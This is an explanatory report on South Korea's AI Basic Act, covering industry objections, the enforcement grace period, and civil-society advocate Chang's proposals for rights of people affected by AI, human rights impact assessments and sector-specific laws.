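The law firm Hwawoo (2024), in *「자동화된 결정에 대한 조치 기준」 행정예고*, describes how the Privacy Commission proposed to apply it. If someone refuses an automated decision that seriously affects their rights or duties, the organisation must suspend it or have a person process the case again. If they ask for an explanation of such a decision, the organisation must give one that is individual, concise and easy to understand. People can also submit corrections or further information and ask for a review. The organisation may turn down a request for a legitimate reason, which it must weigh against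 the harm to the person. The maximum fine is 30 million won, the same as under the AI Basic Act.

Chang's patient would seldom benefit, because a doctor will normally look at a scan before making a diagnosis, so the decision is not fully automated. The rejected applicant might benefit. The draft standard's test is whether someone with proper authority had a "real and meaningful" part in the decision, and a recruiter who signs whatever the software recommends may not meet it.

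The article also excludes fully automated official decisions under the General Act on Public Administration. Chang and colleagues report that the legislators thought ordinary administrative law already protected people in such cases. The exclusion was still narrow in late 2024, when Chang and colleagues found only one law that allowed such decisions, on imported food.

### The industry's complaints

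Technology companies complained that the Act does too much. The Business Software Alliance (BSA), whose members include Microsoft, IBM and OpenAI, asked the ministry in December 2025 to suspend all the duties on operators. It also wanted investigations allowed only on reasonable grounds to believe that a company had broken the law, and office inspections only with a court's permission. ITIF, a Washington think tank, argues in *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) that the Act covers ordinary software and imposes heavy paperwork on companies without testing whether their systems work safely. ITIF would replace the high-impact duties with measurable standards for each sector.

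The industry is closer to Chang than one might expect on who should have duties. CCIA, a trade association for computer and communications companies, wrote in October 2025 that the Act and the draft decree do not separate developers from deployers clearly enough. It wanted "user" to mean only the person who finally receives the product or service, and it wanted most duties to fall on deployers, because they decide how and where a system operates. BSA objected to Article 26(3) for a similar reason. It said that only the organisation that knows the actual setting can provide human oversight, so a developer cannot do it on that organisation's behalf.

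These groups want to shift responsibility away from their own members, while Chang wants to add duties for the hospital without relieving the developer of its own. But both argue that whoever controls the use of a system is best able to prevent harm from it, and the ministry's treatment of the hospital is hard to reconcile with that argument.

Readers of the Act disagree even about whom it protects. In its table of definitions, ITIF reads Article 34 as providing for explanations to affected persons, but Park does not.

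The ministry said it included Article 26(3) so that two companies would not have the same duties for one system. It also said it would "prioritise promotion over regulation", in line with its view that AI was still at an early stage. The joint opinion had answered that argument with two events from late 2023: an industrial robot had crushed a worker it mistook for a box, and KB Kookmin Bank had dismissed 240 call-centre staff after introducing AI. The robot is the better example, because a duty to manage risks might have prevented the death, whereas nothing the groups proposed for high-risk AI would have stopped the bank from cutting jobs.

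### A year without fines

The ministry decided to hold back fines for at least a year, a length of time between those requested by different parts of the industry. CCIA had suggested pausing enforcement for six months to a year. At a parliamentary hearing in February 2025, companies wanted two to three years, according to the headline of Asia Business Daily's *Now is the Korean AI Golden Time*. The ministry explained that companies needed time to prepare and that it wanted to limit confusion. This reasoning was fair, since the consultation on the decree closed only a month before the Act took effect, and the drafts came with some 400 pages of guidelines.

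According to BSA, the ministry's policy paper described the grace period as having practically the same effect as suspending the rules. BSA disagreed, because companies would still have to obey the law, cooperate with investigations and carry out orders. The ministry seems closer to the truth in ordinary cases, because it plans to investigate only exceptional ones during the grace period. The delay makes little difference to the patient in Chang's example, because the Act places no duty on the hospital that a fine could enforce.

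## What rules does Chang propose instead?

Chang proposes that AI law focus on protecting the people AI systems affect. Anyone who uses an AI system on patients, job applicants or workers would owe duties directly to them and would have to check for possible harm before putting the system into use.

### Why "affected person" and not "victim"

The airport project showed how little victims may be able to prove after they are harmed. Someone becomes an "affected person" as soon as an organisation applies an AI system to them, so they can have rights before anything goes wrong. Chang told Kim that hospitals compare AI products to find the best one but give little active thought to their patients' rights. Chang said that merely introducing the term "affected person" in Korea lets these patients know that they have rights.

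The approach comes from the field of business and human rights, which campaigners developed in the 1990s and 2000s to hold multinational companies to account. A company should look for risks in advance, act on those it finds and remedy any harm that follows. Companies long treated this as symbolic, but an international standard came in 2011 and European due diligence laws in the 2020s. Chang uses the term "human rights" here rather than "basic rights", which in Korea means the rights in the constitution. Those do not yet include the rights of people affected by algorithms.

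Chang lists three such rights. The first is people's right to know that an organisation has introduced a system and that it applies to them. The second is the right to be heard, which includes getting an explanation of the result, contesting it and commenting while the organisation assesses the system's impact. The third is the right to refuse the system or opt out of it.

The Act's general principles cover only part of the second right. Article 3 provides for an explanation as far as technically and reasonably possible, but doesn't mention contesting or refusing the result. Advance notice under Article 31 goes to the user, which may be the hospital rather than the patient.

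Kim Myung-joo, who heads the government's AI Safety Institute, likewise told ZDNet Korea in November 2026 that AI can harm people who never chose to use it, though Kim used the older word "victim".

### Three layers and a call-centre worker

Chang sorts the rights into three layers, which concern the data that goes into a system, the algorithm that processes it, and the long-term effects on people's work, health or care. Chang uses a call-centre worker as an example for the data and the long-term effects.

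The company trains an AI on the worker's calls without telling the worker. Chang says the worker should have a right to know and a right to keep the calls out of the training data. Chang says Korean law does not yet grant the second right and advises unions to bargain for it. Some American unions have won agreements that the employer will not use the content of calls to evaluate individuals, but these agreements still let the company train a system that may later replace the worker.

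The demand for an opt-out came from American illustrators, who saw AI-generated images threatening their jobs and wanted their work removed from the training data. According to Chang, companies fought hard against an opt-out in California, and the 2024 debate there ended with only a disclosure requirement. An opt-out is weaker than prior consent because people have to object after the fact, and Korean activists spent years resisting companies that wanted to replace prior consent with a similar system. Chang still wants to develop the opt-out because prior consent is hardly practical at this scale.

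Even then, one person's refusal achieves little. If a single worker withdraws their calls, the model will still learn much the same from thousands of colleagues and set the same pace or take over the same job. Chang concedes that nobody has worked out what an individual right of refusal should look like in systems with collective effects.

Suppose the company also uses AI to score the calls, and a low score costs the worker a bonus. The rights over the algorithm would let the worker demand an explanation, or refuse the scoring and have a supervisor listen to the calls instead. The company would have to document how the system was built and used, and a regulator could inspect the documents.

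Companies object that explanations would expose trade secrets. Chang would have a regulator or an outside expert examine the source code rather than require companies to publish it, which few workers could read anyway. This addresses the secrecy concern better than the technical one, because the code of a deep-learning model does not show why a particular call got a low score. An inspector would have to test the system, for instance by comparing the scores of workers with different accents.

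Chang also told Kim that EU law requires companies above a certain size to appoint an independent auditor. That rule is in the Digital Services Act, not the AI Act, and applies to the largest online platforms and search engines, so it would not cover a call centre in Europe either.

A call centre could respect all these rights and still wear its workers out. Chang says that AI depersonalises the work and makes people keep up with a machine, which is more a question of labour rights than of data or algorithms. Unions would have to identify such effects in workplaces, and health experts would have to do so in hospitals. This is the least developed of the three layers, because Chang does not say exactly what employers would owe workers. KB Kookmin Bank's call-centre dismissals fall under this layer. Chang told the Heinrich Böll Foundation that the digital justice movement increasingly calls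 for a "just transition", a term from climate politics for protecting the people who lose from an economic change.

### From the 2022 guidelines to Article 35

An organisation that wants to avoid such effects has to look for them before it introduces a system. The Human Rights Commission helped bring this idea into Korean AI policy. Chang says the Institute's efforts to win over the Commission began with the Lee Luda affair. But by mid-2020 the Commission had already urged the Assembly to include human rights protections in an AI industry bill, as Park Cheol-eung reported in *Human Rights Commission Urges Inclusion of Human Rights Protection in AI Legislation*.

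After studying European attempts to assess the human rights impact of AI, the Institute proposed that the Commission draw on its experience with human rights impact assessments in public institutions to assess AI. The Institute also did research for the guidelines that the Commission announced on 17 May 2022.

These guidelines called for transparency and explanation, self-determination, a ban on discrimination, human rights impact assessments and a law that grades AI by risk. The Commission's reason was close to Chang's, that affected people had no say in whether and how organisations introduced AI. It could only make recommendations, which it addressed to the prime minister, the Science Ministry, the Privacy Commission and the regulators for communications, competition and finance. The recipients listed in Cho's report, *Human Rights Commission Establishes AI Human Rights Guidelines*, do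 not include the labour or health ministers, whose fields Chang now accuses the Science Ministry of neglecting.

The Act includes the assessment in a weaker form. Article 35 only calls for operators of high-impact AI to make an effort to assess its effects on fundamental rights, though Chang told the Heinrich Böll Foundation that the Act has provisions "requiring" them to do so.

Chang also objects that the Science Ministry controls the budget and staff for the assessments and gives the work to its own agencies, while the Commission has no part in it. Chang grants that the ministry handles security threats and technical safety well. The Commission did comment on the draft decree, and the *Korea CSO Joint Statement*, from a group of civil society organisations, urged the government to accept the Commission's recommendations. The Commission's dismissal of the Lee Luda complaint suggests that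 it would probably need a new mandate to take on a formal role.

Chang also objects that the draft decree told operators to assess only discrimination and liberties such as data protection, leaving out social rights such as labour and health. Chang suspects that the ministry doesn't know these rights well because other ministries deal with them. The Act does not require the omission. Article 35 refers to basic rights, and the constitution's chapter on rights covers both the right to organise and the protection of health. Gaumond and Régis (2023) had likewise argued in *Assessing Impacts of AI on Human Rights* that assessments should look beyond privacy and non-discrimination.

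By Chang's standard, a call centre that planned to score its staff would first let them comment and take part in the assessment. It would record how it handled each objection, including any it rejected. It would examine workload and health as well as privacy and bias, and the Human Rights Commission would be involved.

The EU's AI Act does not go this far. Article 27 requires an assessment mainly from public bodies and private providers of public services, and from banks and insurers for certain uses, so a private call centre would not normally have to do one. The article also does not require anyone to consult affected people. In *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act*, a report linked to a Spanish coalition of 17 organisations, Russo Botero and Scott (2025) call for such participation.

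Companies worry about the cost of assessments, and CCIA counted the assessment requirements among the serious problems in the draft decree. Chang thinks participation keeps an assessment from becoming a mere formality, but it also makes each one slower and more expensive, and Chang does not estimate by how much.

Some organisations already do part of this work. State-owned companies began applying human rights assessments after the finance ministry, at the Commission's request, added human rights management to their performance reviews. Chang says foreign investors also want private Korean companies to follow the European due diligence laws. The Moon government planned to make listed companies comply from 2025, but the Yoon government backed away from the plan.

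### A law for each sector

Chang wants special laws for fields such as health and labour, because a ministry can supervise AI in its field only if a law gives it the power. Chang does not expect a framework law run by a ministry that promotes industry to be sufficient. Chang cites an International Labour Organization (ILO) report on workers' data rights, which found that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, worked poorly in employment because data regulators did not understand workplaces well enough.

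Chang's model is the EU's Platform Work Directive, which covers people who work through apps such as ride-hailing and delivery services. As Chang explained to Kim, it closes two gaps in the GDPR. The GDPR leaves it to each person to defend their own data, whereas the Directive lets unions and other worker representatives obtain information and intervene. The Directive also drops the GDPR's condition that a decision must be fully automated before protections against automated decisions apply.

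Chang traces the second change to lawsuits by Uber and Ola drivers over the scores and jobs that the companies' algorithms gave them. The court applied the rule on automated decisions to a decision that Ola had fully automated. Where a person had taken part, it applied only the right of access to one's data, which in Chang's view did not oblige the company to explain anything. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that people had played little more than a symbolic role in some of Uber's dismissals, so the older law could cover some decisions that a person had merely signed. The Directive avoids this dispute over the human role because it also covers systems that only support a decision.

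Under a similar Korean law, the call-centre workers' union could find out how the system scores calls even if a supervisor approves every score. It could also bargain for everyone, so no worker would have to refuse alone. But most Korean workers do not belong to a union. The Directive itself would not cover an ordinary call centre, though Chang says the ILO has proposed extending such protections to all workers. The Directive is also largely untested, since EU member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law.

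Korean legislators have so far concentrated on the Basic Act. Ahn (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지*, counted nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August 2026. One, by Jeon Jong-deok of the Progressive Party and ten others, would classify AI as high-impact if it strongly influences decisions on job placement, task allocation or personnel management. This would probably cover the call-centre system, but the duties would still fall on the supplier, not the employer, unless the ministry changed its view of users.

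The presidential committee on AI strategy wants fewer separate AI laws. On 6 November 2026 it adopted a framework under which ministries should first consider amending the Basic Act or existing sector laws. Park Jong-jin (2026), in *기본법 우선 등 'AI 입법 프레임워크' 나왔다*, reports that legislators had filed 477 bills mentioning AI in 29 months, nearly five times the monthly rate of the previous Assembly. The committee's vice-chair, Ha Jung-woo, said consistent laws would make the rules predictable for companies and reassure the public, according to ETNews. A new labour law on AI now looks less likely, but Chang could still get much of what it would contain through changes to existing labour statutes.

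### Care robots and social policy

Chang's complaint about the Science Ministry extends to AI policy as a whole, which Chang wants the government to treat as social policy and not only as industrial policy. For example, Chang told the Heinrich Böll Foundation that the government's AI Action Plan presents AI-based care as an answer to an ageing population. Nursing homes cost the state more than care at home, so the plan would put robots into households to keep people there longer, and would also build up a robotics industry. Chang asks whether this improves care.

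Such devices are already common. One is Hyodol, a robot doll with the persona of a seven-year-old grandchild. By October 2022, according to the manufacturer's figures in an editorial note in Kim's interview, 118 of 254 local governments had distributed 5,800 of the dolls, and some 300 care organisations had used them to collect about 240 million items of data in three years.

An official who worked on one local scheme told Chang that the robots would not understand the strong dialects of old people in the countryside, and that officials could not say so in public. This is one unnamed person's prediction, but a simple trial could test it. Chang also worries about robots that make decisions about medication. The more steps a robot takes on its own, the harder it is to determine who is responsible for a mistake. Many old people may well want to stay at home longer, and a robot might help them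 do so, but Chang objects that nobody is studying the long-term effects on them, and that the plan's supporters discuss the robot industry but not better conditions for care workers.

Chang blames the way the government makes policy. Chang says that the Science Ministry runs the AI strategy committee almost entirely, that about 80 per cent of the members are men, and that few represent citizens or workers. The health ministry commented on the plan, but Chang calls such consultation little more than a formality. The Action Plan describes about a hundred meetings in three months and a council of vice-ministers from different ministries. So the social ministries were represented, but the number of meetings doesn't show whether anyone acted on their advice.

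Better policy would also need better evidence of what AI does. In the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *AI Governance and Information Rights. (Part 3. The Dilemma of Civil Society)* (2026), Chang says that civil society groups mostly write norms and proposals, and depend on independent researchers and investigative reporters for this evidence. Research money, however, goes mainly to developing and promoting AI. Chang does not want campaigners to avoid the technology, and the Institute has published guidelines on generative AI for them. Some women's groups, for example, are fighting deepfakes while considering whether AI could improve their counselling for survivors of violence.

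### AI Civil Action

AI Civil Action, the coalition that now campaigns for much of this programme, grew out of earlier joint efforts. In April 2025, before the presidential election, thirty human rights, labour, media, environmental and consumer groups called for AI policy that gives the risks as much weight as the benefits. Their press release, *시민사회, 21대 대통령선거 디지털·AI 시대 민주주의 정책 요구* (2025), lists Chang as the Institute's contact. In January 2026, seventeen groups told the government that its draft Action Plan neglected AI's risks, corporate accountability and individual rights, according to MLex's *South Korea civil society submits comments on AI action plan* (2026).

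AI Civil Action, in full the Civil Society Joint Action for Strengthening AI Accountability and Publicness, followed in late March. Its two main demands, reflected in its name, are that companies answer for their systems and that AI serve the public. The group wants a stronger AI Basic Act, and Chang adds that the social ministries and the Human Rights Commission should have a real say in AI policy.

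The coalition's efforts have achieved little so far. Its opinion on the data centre law came too late, and the Assembly passed the data protection exception that Chang had criticised. The most promising official step, the plan to make affected people the ones the Act protects, dates from February, a month before the coalition formed, though the January comments may have helped. On 6 November 2026, the day the strategy committee adopted its framework, AI Civil Action held a public forum in Seoul, which the Digital Justice Network announced under the title "Stop the runaway AI". The forum followed a series of workshops and was meant to work out common goals.
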